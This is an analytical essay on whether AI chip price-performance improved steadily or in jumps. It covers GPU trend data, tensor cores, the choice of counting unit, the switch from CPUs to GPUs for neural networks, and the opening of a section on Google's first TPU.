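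| Chips | Measure | Total gain | Gain from specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Frames per second in video games | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 |
| FPGAs running AlexNet | Operations per second | about 24 | up to 6 |
| FPGAs running VGG-16 | Operations per second | about 9 | up to 6 |
| Custom Bitcoin miners | Hashes per second per mm² | almost 600 | about 2 |

Over several generations of GPUs, from 65-nanometre chips to 16-nanometre ones, nearly all of the improvement came from transistors. The first design on a new process tended to make worse use of its transistors than the last design on the old one.

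But these GPUs were rendering video games, and the newest were from the Pascal generation, the last before tensor cores. Google's TPU appears in the paper only as an illustration. The neural-network chips in the table are FPGAs, general-purpose chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. Specialization contributed far more on these chips than on GPUs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this contribution to level off as the field matured. It had already stopped growing among the fastest designs, where further speed came from using more of the chip. Still, they wrote in an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that returns in deep learning were still improving.

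In the Bitcoin result, even the weakest custom miner did about 1,000 times as much per square millimetre as the baseline CPU. This follows because the best custom miner did about 600,000 times as much as the CPU, but only about 600 times as much as the weakest custom miner. Fuchs and Wentzlaff write that a new kind of chip brought a "non-recurring boost", after which gains came mainly from better transistors. Their paper is therefore evidence of steady progress between changes of platform, but not across them. It measures speed and energy, so it doesn't show what happened to cost.

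### Testing for a break

A straight line can fit well even when the data contain a jump. Suppose price-performance grows 30% a year for 16 years and also triples at once halfway through. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points would show growth of 44% a year and no jump. The jump would show in the residuals, the distances between the points and the line, because points just before it would lie below the line and points just after it would lie above.

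A proper test adds terms for the suspected break to the equation of the line:

ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *t*₀) + error

Here *t* is a chip's release date, *t*₀ is the date of the suspected break, and *D* is 0 for chips released before that date and 1 for later ones. The coefficient *c* measures a one-time jump, and *d* measures a lasting change in the growth rate. Steady improvement means both are close to zero. A level shift, of the kind Epoch AI's parallel lines suggest, means a large *c* and a *d* near zero.

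Such a test has several requirements:

- The researcher has to choose the date for an outside reason, such as the launch of the first tensor cores. Anyone who tries every date and keeps the best one will often find a break by chance, unless the test allows for the search.
- The alternative has to state how large a jump would matter. A result that is "not significant" may only mean that the data are too noisy.
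- There have to be enough chips on both sides of the date. If releases were evenly spread and the break came in the middle, the published intervals imply that a jump among all 470 GPUs would stand out at about 1.6 times. Among the 26 machine-learning GPUs, it would have to be about fourfold. The V100's tensor cores were four times as fast as its ordinary cores in FP16, so a jump of that size could easily escape notice in the smaller group.
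- The residuals need checking for runs of points on the same side of the line, and for groups of related chips that should not count as independent evidence.

AI Impacts, Epoch AI, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff report no test of this kind for the trends described here. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared the slopes for different groups of GPUs, but equal slopes are not evidence against a level shift.

The larger problem is what the data leave out, which better statistics would not fix. FP32 speeds describe ordinary cores, so an FP32 trend cannot show a jump due to tensor cores or shorter formats. In FP16, the V100 was nearly six times as fast as the P100 with its tensor cores, but only about 1.5 times as fast without them. That smaller gain is close to what growth of 36% a year would produce over the 14 months between the two. The data also omit the move from CPUs to GPUs, because neither Hobbhahn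 and Besiroglu's data nor Epoch AI's database contains CPUs.

FP32 speed has also improved less regularly from chip to chip than the long trend suggests. The table uses Epoch AI's speeds and release dates for Nvidia's main data-center GPUs. The last column shows the gain that a doubling every 2.3 years would have produced.

| Chip | Release | FP32 TFLOP/s | Gain over previous chip | Gain expected from trend |
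|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 11 | – | – |
| V100 | June 2017 | 16 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 19 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 67 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 62 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

From the P100 to the B200, FP32 speed grew only about 24% a year. Nvidia probably gave tensor cores transistors that it could have used for FP32. In 2017, AI Impacts saw that 64-bit performance per dollar was getting worse, guessed that designers were sacrificing 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed, and set the 64-bit data aside as a poor guide to progress. FP32 is now a poor guide for the same reason, at least for buyers who train neural networks.

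The FP32 trend is still useful for measuring jumps. The elevenfold advantage Epoch AI found for tensor-core FP16 equals 8.5 years of progress at the 2022 study's rate of 33% a year. At AI Impacts' slower rates from 2017, it equals 10 to 17 years, enough to pass the ten-year threshold.

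## The case that the answer depends on what is counted

People who see a jump and people who see steady growth mostly agree about which chips came out, how fast they were and roughly what they cost, but disagree about which operations to count. A third view is that most of the disagreement comes from that choice, because the same GPUs at the same prices can show a tenfold gain every 17 years or every five.

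### One market, three growth rates

Those two rates come from AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal. The group collected 38,138 Amazon, Newegg and eBay prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020, and matched them with peak speeds from TechPowerUp, a hardware database. To exclude one-off bargains, it dropped the cheapest 5% of offers in each short period, took the best that remained, and fitted an exponential trend. It did this for FP32, FP16 and FP16 fused multiply-adds.

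| Operation counted | Period | Years per tenfold gain, market prices (95% interval) | Same, launch prices | Group's best guess | Yearly growth per dollar at that guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2011–2020 | 17 (16.3–18.1) | 12.5 | 17 | 14.5% |
| FP16 | 2015–2020 | 10 (8.8–11) | 8 | 10 | 26% |
| FP16 multiply-adds | 2015–2020 | 4.5 (4–5.2) | 4 | 5 | 58% |

The name of the last category is misleading. A fused multiply-add computes *a* × *b* + *c* in one instruction and rounds only once. Ordinary Nvidia cores have done this since 2010, and AI Impacts put every ordinary FP16 speed into the multiply-add series too. The series adds tensor cores by using the tensor-core speed for GPUs that have them and the ordinary FP16 speed for the rest.

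AI Impacts estimated that certain tensor-core GPUs improved on the best existing price by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times. That is enough to explain the whole difference between the two FP16 rates. Over five years, the slower rate of tenfold per decade gives a gain of 3.2 times, and the faster rate of tenfold per five years gives a gain of ten, which is 3.2 times as large. So the fast trend looks like the slower trend plus a single step. Extending the fast trend to 2025 would have meant predicting another tenfold gain without knowing whether a second invention like the tensor core would supply it.

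By the group's method of measuring jumps, a 3.2-fold gain equals five years of progress on the FP16 trend and 8.5 years on the FP32 trend, both below the ten-year threshold.

The data have several weaknesses. The FP32 series starts four years before the others, although a later start probably wouldn't have made FP32 prices appear to fall faster, since the lowest launch price for FP32 speed, three cents per billion FLOP/s, had not fallen since 2017. Few GPUs with tensor cores were on the market, and one cheap card can supply many consecutive points, so the estimates are probably less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. Retail sites also don't show what a company pays for thousands of GPUs.

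Cryptocurrency miners drove up GPU prices in 2017, the year Nvidia introduced tensor cores, and the higher prices could have hidden part of a jump in compute per dollar. Leaving out the mining boom changes little for FP32, where compute per dollar was growing at a rate of tenfold every 16 years before the boom. For FP16, the study gives two contradictory figures for the period before the boom. It reports that prices fell 14% a year and that compute per dollar grew tenfold in about eight years, but a tenfold gain would take about 15 years if prices fell 14% a year.

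### Reassigning the chip's area

A GPU has limited space, and transistors used for one kind of arithmetic are often unavailable for another. Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, told AI Impacts about this constraint. AI Impacts therefore suggested that the faster fall in FP16 prices might be a "catching up" effect, in which designers gave more of the chip to 16-bit arithmetic without any deeper technological progress.

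Suppose a chip gives a quarter of its arithmetic area to 16-bit units and the rest to 32-bit units. The next chip, made by the same process and sold at the same price, gives half to each. FP16 speed per dollar doubles and FP32 speed per dollar falls by a third, even though neither kind of unit has improved. A designer can repeat this only until the 16-bit units fill the available area. Writing about the GPUs of its time, AI Impacts guessed that FP16 could be much cheaper if an entire GPU were devoted to it.

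Later chips support this account. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP64 speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. By 2025, AMD's best GPU was about 63 times as fast in FP64 as Nvidia's B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues infer that Nvidia shifted transistors from FP64 to the shorter formats that AI uses.

The gain is still real under this explanation, because a buyer who trains neural networks gets more useful arithmetic for the same money. But the explanation changes the forecast, since a gain from reassigned area should slow down when little area is left to reassign.

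### Second thoughts about FP32

Marius Hobbhahn, who produced the 2022 estimate of a doubling every 2.5 years with Besiroglu, later added a note to that study. He still considered it accurate in a narrow technical sense, but wrote that FP32 was the wrong thing to look at in modern machine learning because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter formats. He said that he and Besiroglu had known this at the time.

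The FP32 results had led him to believe that compute was growing more slowly than people thought and that most progress came from spending more money. He still thinks spending accounts for most of the progress, but now believes that effective compute has probably grown faster than Moore's law. He worried that readers without a background in machine learning had learned the wrong lesson, which seems reasonable given how widely the figures have spread. Giattino and colleagues similarly caution that modern AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic than the FP32 plotted in their chart.

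Epoch AI warned in its 2023 study that FP32 price-performance is biased against specialised machine-learning chips. The best-value product in its table was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over an assumed two-year life. At the card's listed speed of 61 TFLOP/s, that implies a price of about $900. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in the same year. The gaming card therefore offers about 30 times as much speed per dollar as the H100 in FP32, but only about four times as much in 16-bit arithmetic with the H100's tensor cores included.

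Epoch AI points out that some cheap chips lack the fast connections or the reliability that large clusters need. Neither FP32 nor FP16 speed measures these qualities, so even the better unit could lead a laboratory to buy the wrong chips.

### Whether to pool ordinary and tensor cores

If FP32 is the wrong unit, 16-bit speed is the obvious replacement. But researchers who use it still disagree about how fast it has grown. The sharpest dispute is between Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues, who work at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The MIT group collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found launch prices for 68 of them. It compares its yearly growth rates with Epoch AI's as follows:

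| Operations counted | Speed, MIT | Speed, Epoch AI | Speed per dollar, MIT | Speed per dollar, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62% | 36% | 41% | 30% |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 73% | – | 50% | – |
| 32-bit | 51% | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| 32-bit, with sparsity | 61% | – | 40% | – |

Within the MIT data alone, annual growth in compute per dollar ranges from 31% to 50%. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies compute per dollar by 15 and the higher rate by 57. Including FP64 would widen the range, because FP64 speed per dollar grew by only 5% a year on the GPUs with few FP64 units.

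Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their rates differ from Epoch AI's. One is the choice of chips. Epoch AI covers about 170 devices from many vendors, so rarely used products influence its trend, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues include only the type of chip that dominates AI work. This probably helps explain the difference in speed, but it explains less of the difference in compute per dollar, because Epoch AI calculated its 30% figure for leading data-center GPUs.

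The other reason is how they treat tensor cores. Epoch AI intends to keep ordinary and tensor speeds in separate series, but its 16-bit data include some tensor speeds. The MIT group puts both into one series and uses the tensor-core speed whenever a chip has one. It argues that the two kinds of core compete for the same chip area, so a decline in one can make room for a gain in the other. As a result, the H100's 32-bit speed is 67 TFLOP/s in Epoch AI's FP32 series but about 495 in the MIT group's, which counts TF32 as a 32-bit format.

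Differences in inflation adjustment can't explain the gap. Epoch AI adjusts for inflation and the MIT group doesn't, but adjusting the MIT figures would raise the older chips' prices in today's money, which would increase the MIT rate and widen the gap.

Pooling is better for measuring what buyers gained over the whole period. Someone who replaced a 2007 GPU with a 2025 one got tensor cores too, and a series that excludes them misses most of the improvement. But pooling with a single trend line is a poor way to find a jump, because the line shows a sudden increase as gradual growth. Nvidia GPUs gained fast FP16 in 2016, which doubled their speed relative to FP32, and tensor cores in 2017, which multiplied the V100's FP16 speed by another four. Together, these made an eightfold increase near the middle of the 18 years the MIT group covered.

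A rough calculation shows that an eightfold step in the middle of the period would leave growth of about 18% a year on either side of it, if the chips were evenly spread over the period and prices followed their usual trend. The step would equal about 12 years of progress at that rate. The same data could therefore fit either growth of 41% a year or growth of 18% a year with one substantial jump. The MIT group reports no test that would distinguish between the two.

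The pooled series also mixes number formats. GPUs before 2016 could run 16-bit arithmetic only through software emulation, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use those chips' FP32 speeds as their 16-bit speeds. They argue, fairly, that this accurately reflects what the chips could do. Still, their 16-bit trend includes one switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, the same kind of change they object to in Huang's law, though on a smaller scale.

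They also discuss work by the economist Martin Baily and his co-authors, who found that the price of a unit of GPU speed fell by about 24% a year. Baily's group used FP32 speeds from ordinary cores and included mobile, desktop, workstation and data-center GPUs. Taken literally, a 24% annual price fall means that a dollar buys about 32% more each year (1/0.76), close to Epoch AI's 30%. But the group's separate rates, a 23% rise in speed and a 1% fall in price, imply only 24% more per dollar. Treating the 24% as a fall in price rather than a rise in speed per dollar therefore adds about 8 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between Epoch AI's and MIT's estimates.

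### Weighting each operation by its length

Another option is to count every format but give narrow operations less weight. The US government needed such a measure when it restricted exports of AI chips to China, since a plain count would have let a chip's rating depend on the format that its maker chose to quote. Its measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second, in trillions × bits per number

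This is the same weighting by bit length that Epoch AI used for its figure of 49% a year. The score leaves out sparsity, and a chip that supports several formats receives the highest of its scores. The October 2022 rule set a threshold of 4,800 for chips that also had fast links to other chips. That corresponds to 300 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format or 600 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format.

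The table shows how the measured growth in speed of Nvidia's main data-center GPUs depends on the unit used. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. They come mainly from Epoch AI, with figures for the B300's shorter formats from Del Sozzo and colleagues. The yearly rates cover April 2016 to August 2025.

| Chip | FP32, ordinary cores | 16-bit, fastest unit | Narrowest format | TPP |
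|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 10.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 (FP16) | 339 |
| V100 (2017) | 16 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 2,000 |
| A100 (2020) | 19 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | 5,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 990 | 1,980 (FP8, INT8) | 15,800 |
| B200 (2024) | 62 | 2,250 | 9,000 (FP4) | 36,000 |
| B300 (2025) | 80 | 2,250 | 14,000 (FP4) | 56,000 |
| B300 relative to P100 | 7.5 times | 106 times | 660 times | 165 times |
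| Yearly growth | 24% | 65% | 100% | 73% |

(The A100 also has a 4-bit integer mode. At the usual doubling of speed, it would leave the chip's TPP unchanged. Epoch AI lists the B300 at 2,500 in 16-bit formats.)

TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, so it stays the same when halving the bits doubles the speed. The P100 performs 10.6 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 21.2 trillion in FP16, and its TPP is about 339 in both formats.

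Tensor cores still raise TPP, because they perform more operations of the same bit length. The V100 scores 2,000 with its tensor cores and would score about 500 with its ordinary cores, in either FP32 or FP16. The largest single step in the P100-to-B300 history therefore still appears in TPP, as a nearly sixfold increase from one chip to the next.

The B300 is an exception to the cancelling because its FP4 speed is 3.1 times its FP8 speed instead of twice. It therefore scores 56,000 in FP4 but 36,000 in FP8 or FP16. By the MIT group's figures, it is no faster than the B200 in the longer formats. Its higher official score comes entirely from extra 4-bit speed, which should arguably not count in a measure designed to ignore bit length.

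This affects Epoch AI's newer figures because by the end of 2025 the GB300, from the same generation as the B300, accounted for more than half of spending on the chips Epoch AI tracks. If the GB300's FP4 advantage is as large as the B300's, measuring its performance in longer formats lowers the growth of performance per dollar since 2023 from 49% a year to about 40%, using Epoch AI's quarterly data and the same type of fit. The GB300's advantage over the P100 falls from 37 times per dollar to about 24. It is then a little under two years ahead of a trend of 33% growth a year, instead of 3.4 years ahead.

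Adjusting for price lowers all the growth rates in the table, but they still differ widely. If the B300 shares the GB300's 5.5-fold price increase over the P100, a dollar in 2025 bought about 1.4 times as much FP32 speed as in 2016, 19 times as much 16-bit speed, 30 times as much TPP, and 120 times as much speed in the narrowest format. These gains range from 3% to 67% a year.

The weights in TPP are a convention, and there is no particular reason to think they are right. TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. That fraction would probably be smaller if operations were weighted by the silicon their multipliers need, and about a quarter if they were weighted by memory traffic. A user whose model works equally well in 4 bits would value the two operations equally.

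### Where the three views part

Choosing a unit removes much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The three views differ on six points:

1. **The baseline.** Nvidia measures from an older GPU and the long trends leave out CPUs, so neither can show how large the move from CPUs to GPUs was. The answer to that depends on how well the CPU program used its processor.
2. **The unit of counting.** The candidates are FP32 operations, 16-bit operations, operations in the narrowest format and operations weighted by their length.
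3. **Delivered speed.** All the growth rates above use peak speeds. A jump in peak speed helps a buyer only as far as real programs can use it, and the two can grow at different rates. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, for example, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6 times.
4. **Price.** Much of the evidence for a step change concerns speed per chip. Evidence for steady growth uses prices, but these may be launch prices, retail offers, shares of a server or, for Google's and Amazon's chips, estimates of what the companies pay their manufacturers.
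5. **Timing.** A new chip makes a jump possible on the day it ships. If buyers and programmers take years to adopt it, the average dollar sees a slope.
6. **The worth of a low-precision operation.** Supporters of the step-change view count an FP4 operation as a full operation, and those who follow only FP32 don't count it at all. Its real value depends on how much it contributes to a model's quality, which no chip specification can settle.

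## Neural networks move from CPUs to GPUs

The long price trends leave out the move from CPUs to GPUs. Researchers who switched between 2004 and 2013 often reported that a graphics card trained their networks 40 or even 70 times as fast as a CPU. Engineers at Intel, which makes CPUs, put the average advantage at 2.5 times. Three of these measurements, including Intel's, used the same card, Nvidia's GTX 280 of 2008, so the results differ mostly because of the task, the CPU, and how well the program used the CPU.

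### The reported speed-ups

GPUs were hard to program at first. Until 2007, a programmer had to translate a problem into graphical operations (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on a graphics card this way in 2004. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard rearranged networks that slide small filters across an image so that each layer became a matrix multiplication. They ran the multiplications on a GPU, and also sped up the CPU version with a tuned library. Cireşan and colleagues describe the GPU speed-ups of this period as relatively modest.

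In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C. The first claim of a large GPU speedup for deep networks came from Stanford University, in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009). The paper compared a GTX 280 with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU for training restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn patterns from unlabelled data. The CPU used Goto BLAS, the faster of two tuned matrix libraries the researchers tried. The times below are for a million training examples, and the last two columns show those times divided by the size of the network.

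| Connections (millions) | CPU, seconds | GPU, seconds | Speed-up | CPU seconds per million connections | GPU seconds per million connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 843 | 65 |
| 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 | 712 | 44 |
| 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 | 2,539 | 37 |
| 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 | 2,781 | 38 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speed-ups to the GPU working more efficiently on big matrices. But between the second network and the third, the GPU's time per connection fell by only 15%, while the CPU's rose to 3.6 times its earlier value. If the CPU had kept its earlier pace, the speed-up on the third network would have been about 19 instead of 68. They do not explain why the CPU slowed.

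Speed-ups on the group's other tasks were smaller. The GPU was 9 to 10 times as fast on networks made of many small overlapping patches, and 5 to 15 times as fast on sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few basic patterns.

Cireşan and colleagues used the same card to train networks of up to 12 million weights on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They reported a 40-fold speed-up over a quad-core 2.66 GHz CPU. Their best network misread 0.35% of the test digits, fewer than any previously published method. It took 114.5 hours to train, and at a fortieth of the speed it would have taken about six months. A year later, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the same group raised its estimate of the GPU's speed-up to more than 50-fold.

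The 40-fold figure probably reflects a weak baseline. Cireşan and colleagues don't describe their CPU program in detail, but they argue that spreading the work over several cores is difficult and that vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, could give at most a fourfold gain. Their GPU updated up to 5 billion weights a second, so a CPU 40 times slower would update 125 million. At roughly six operations per update, the CPU performed about 0.75 billion floating-point operations a second (GFLOP/s), less than 1% of its peak of about 85 GFLOP/s.

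Even a perfect program would have run well below that peak, because the group trained on one image at a time and the processor had to fetch the weights from memory for each image. Memory speed would then have determined the GPU's advantage over the CPU. The GTX 280's memory was 4.7 times as fast as that of the slightly newer CPU Intel tested. The older CPU had slower memory, so the GPU's advantage over it would have been more than 4.7 times, but probably still well below 40 times.

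### What a tuned CPU program changes

Intel's figure comes from *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010). They ran 14 kernels, the short routines in which demanding programs spend most of their time, on a GTX 280 GPU and Intel's quad-core Core i7-960, using code tuned for each chip. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average, ranging from half as fast on a physics routine to about 15 times as fast on a collision-detection routine.

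The two kernels closest to neural networks matter more here than the average. The GPU was 3.9 times as fast as the CPU in matrix multiplication (364 versus 94 GFLOP/s) and 2.8 times as fast in image convolution, which slides a filter across a picture. The GPU had twice as many transistors, so its advantage per transistor in matrix multiplication was only about twofold.

Comparing a GPU with unoptimized CPU code can greatly inflate the GPU's advantage. The Core i7 has four cores, and each core's vector instructions handle four FP32 numbers at a time, so a program that runs on one core without these instructions can use only a sixteenth of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Compared with such a program, the GPU's 3.9-fold advantage in matrix multiplication would look 62-fold. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in a fluid simulation for which an earlier paper had claimed a 114-fold speed-up.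 After they rewrote the CPU version to use all the cores, vector instructions and a better memory layout, the gap shrank to fivefold.

Intel had an obvious interest in this result, but Nvidia could easily use the same paper as advertising, as CDRinfo's headline *Intel Claims GPUs Are Only Up To 14 Times Faster Than CPUs* shows. Nvidia fairly objected that Intel had tested the previous generation of its GPUs, since the GTX 280 was two years old.

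But Intel's comparison favoured the GPU in one way, because Lee and colleagues left out the time needed to move data to and from the card. They acknowledged that their GPU results were therefore an upper bound. That time can be substantial. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on their GPU took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that. They avoided most of the transfer time by keeping the network's weights on the card throughout training.

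Researchers without Intel's commercial interest also doubted the largest claims. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, discusses tests of three typical computations by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They found that GPUs had a much smaller advantage than the popular 10- to 100-fold figures when both the CPU and GPU programs were well tuned.

Intel's result gives a rough idea of how much tuning might have helped the CPU in the Stanford experiment. Each training update needs about five matrix multiplications, or ten FLOP per connection per example. On the largest network, the GPU therefore delivered about 260 GFLOP/s and the CPU about 3.6, or 7% of its peak. Lee and colleagues reached 92% of peak in matrix multiplication. At that level, the GPU's lead would have shrunk from 73 times to about 6. This is probably the best case for the CPU, since training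 involves more than large matrix multiplications, but it suggests that using a tuned library did not guarantee a strong baseline.

*Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (2011) provides the clearest test, because Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, at Google, improved one CPU program step by step and compared it with a GPU. They ran a speech-recognition network on an Intel Xeon CPU and an Nvidia Tesla C2070 GPU. The network processed speech in frames, one for every hundredth of a second. For each second of speech, the GPU needed 0.49 seconds if it handled one frame at a time and 0.02 seconds if it handled 128 together.

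| CPU program | CPU seconds per second of speech | GPU's advantage, one frame at a time | GPU's advantage, 128 frames at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FP32 | 3.89 | 7.9 | 195 |
| FP32 with vector instructions | 1.36 | 2.8 | 68 |
| 8-bit with vector instructions | 0.47 | 0.96 | 24 |
| The same, eight frames at a time | 0.36 | – | 18 |

The same GPU thus ranged from slightly slower than the CPU to 195 times as fast, depending on the CPU program and the number of frames processed together. A live speech recogniser can't wait for 128 frames, which is more than a second of speech. With both chips processing eight frames at a time, the GPU was 5.4 times as fast. These figures are for running a trained network. Training can use large batches more freely, which helps the GPU.

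At first, the 8-bit network took 1.52 seconds, longer than the vectorised FP32 version. The threefold gain came from using an Intel instruction that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers at once. The complete speech recogniser misrecognised 14.8% of words, about the same as the 14.9% before. Short number formats could therefore speed up CPUs too, so comparing a low-precision accelerator with a CPU running in FP32 attributes the effects of both the hardware and the number format to the accelerator. The same issue comes up with Google's first TPU.

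AlexNet adds little direct evidence about the advantage of GPUs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it in 2012 on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards over five to six days. A later Stanford project measured an overclocked GTX 580 at roughly 800 to 1,000 GFLOP/s in the main operations of a neural network, about ten times what Intel's Core i7 achieved in matrix multiplication. If AlexNet's cards ran at the top of that range, training would have taken about four months on one well-programmed Core i7, and more than five years if the program used only a sixteenth of the CPU's capacity. Four months is too slow for research that needs repeated trials, but a group with twenty such CPUs and a good way to connect them could in principle have trained AlexNet in about a week.

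### The dollar comparison

Two experiments show how a few GPU machines could do the work of a large CPU cluster at lower cost. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) trained a network with a billion connections on ten million images from the internet, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days. Andrew Ng, who worked on this Google experiment, then worked with a Stanford team on a cheaper version. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) trained a similar network with 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 cards. In both experiments, some neurons learned to respond to faces without any labels.

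Coates and colleagues, one of whom worked for Nvidia, give no prices. The Register (2013), a technology news site, put the cost at about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for Stanford's, a ratio of 50. Both figures are round, and Google's works out to only $1,000 for each 16-core machine, which seems low. A higher price for Google's machines would make the ratio larger.

Little of this 50-fold ratio comes from cheaper arithmetic. The GTX 680s each delivered about 700 to 900 GFLOP/s in the main operations, or roughly 10 TFLOP/s for all twelve. Intel's Core i7 achieved about 23 GFLOP/s per core in matrix multiplication. If Google's cores managed only half that, the cluster had about 190 TFLOP/s available, nearly 20 times as much as the GPUs. Yet the cluster took about as long to train a network of similar size.

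| | Google's CPU cluster | Stanford's GPU machines |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cost | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Processors | 16,000 cores | 12 GPUs |
| Speed with well-tuned code | 190–380 TFLOP/s (estimate) | about 10 TFLOP/s |
| GFLOP/s per dollar | 0.19–0.38 | about 0.5 |

By this estimate, the GPUs offered 1.3 to 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar when running tuned code. The remaining factor of roughly 20 to 40 arose because Google's cluster used so little of its capacity, and slow communication between its machines is the likely reason. Coates and colleagues calculate that sending the gradients of a 250-million-weight network over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU computes them in milliseconds per image. They used only three machines, connected by InfiniBand, which is much faster than Ethernet.

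The saving was still real for anyone training such a neural network, and GPUs made it easier by packing enough arithmetic into a few machines. But some of the saving came from the faster network and better software. GPU programs needed tuning too. The Stanford team's first attempt at the central matrix operation reached only 300 GFLOP/s per GPU, and a comparison using that attempt would have made the GPUs look less than half as good. The team increased the speed by changing the structure of the neural network so that groups of neurons shared the same inputs, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications.

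### A jump in price-performance or a late switch

AI Impacts' formula can convert these comparisons into years of progress. The right trend to use is the one for CPUs before researchers switched to GPUs. Cireşan and colleagues write that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, or 58% to 100% a year. The lower rate is close to a doubling every 18 months, the pace Patterson gives for CPUs before they slowed down. The table also includes a rate of 30% a year, since CPUs were already improving more slowly by 2009. For the speed comparisons, it assumes that a GPU and a CPU cost the same.

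| Comparison | Gain | Years at 30% | Years at 58% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, average of Intel's 14 kernels | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Tuned, matrix multiplication | 3.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Untuned, digit recognition | 40 | 14 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Reported cost of Google's and Stanford's machines | 50 | 15 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Weak baseline, Stanford's largest network of 2009 | 73 | 16 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

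The move to GPUs was worth about one to five years of progress when compared with a tuned CPU program, well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The gain was roughly 5 to 16 years over a poorly optimized program, and it passes the threshold only if CPUs were improving slowly. The table also understates the cost of adding a GPU, because the card has to be installed in a computer. If the card doubles the price of the whole machine, the gain per dollar halves, and the GPU's advantage over a tuned CPU program nearly disappears for some tasks.

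The untuned figures do measure a speedup that mattered to researchers, few of whom could write vector instructions. A student who replaced a slow CPU program with a fast GPU program finished 40 times sooner. But much of that gain came from rewriting the program, and the student could have gotten that part without buying a GPU.

Even a real advantage of four or five times could have built up gradually in the market. Suppose GPUs and CPUs offer the same speed per dollar in one year, after which GPUs improve by 40% a year and CPUs by 20%. Nine years later, GPUs offer four times as much speed per dollar. A laboratory that switches then sees its compute per dollar quadruple, although both products have improved at a steady rate. A buyer who chose the best value every year would have switched at the start and seen faster growth from then on, but no jump.

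By 2004, GPUs were fast enough for a few researchers to try neural networks on them, but the early speed-ups were modest. CUDA made GPUs much easier to program in 2007, and large speed-ups appeared within two years. But in 2011, Vanhoucke and colleagues wrote that GPUs were still "the exception rather than the norm" in computing clusters, because of their cost, the reliability of their components and the difficulty of programming them. Meanwhile, the price-performance of GPUs had been growing at a roughly steady rate since at least 2006.

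The evidence therefore suggests that neural-network researchers switched to GPUs late and fairly abruptly, after GPUs had been improving for years, rather than that price-performance jumped. There is weaker evidence on when GPUs first overtook CPUs and how quickly the gap grew. Settling those questions would require a single set of price-performance data for both kinds of chip, measured with tuned programs, from about 2000 to 2012.

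## Google's first TPU and its choice of comparison

In 2015, Google could run the same neural networks on a CPU, a GPU and a chip of its own design, the first TPU, in the same data centres. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The TPU is probably the best-documented candidate for a jump due to specialised hardware. But almost everyone who wrote the paper had worked on the chip, and its advantage depends on which chips they compared it with and how those chips ran.

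### A chip for inference only

Google's engineers had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but decided against them because the few programs that could use such chips could run on spare servers at almost no cost. In 2013, they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day and CPUs ran the speech-recognition networks, Google would have to double its data centres. Google then started an urgent project to build a chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and put the chip into service 15 months later.

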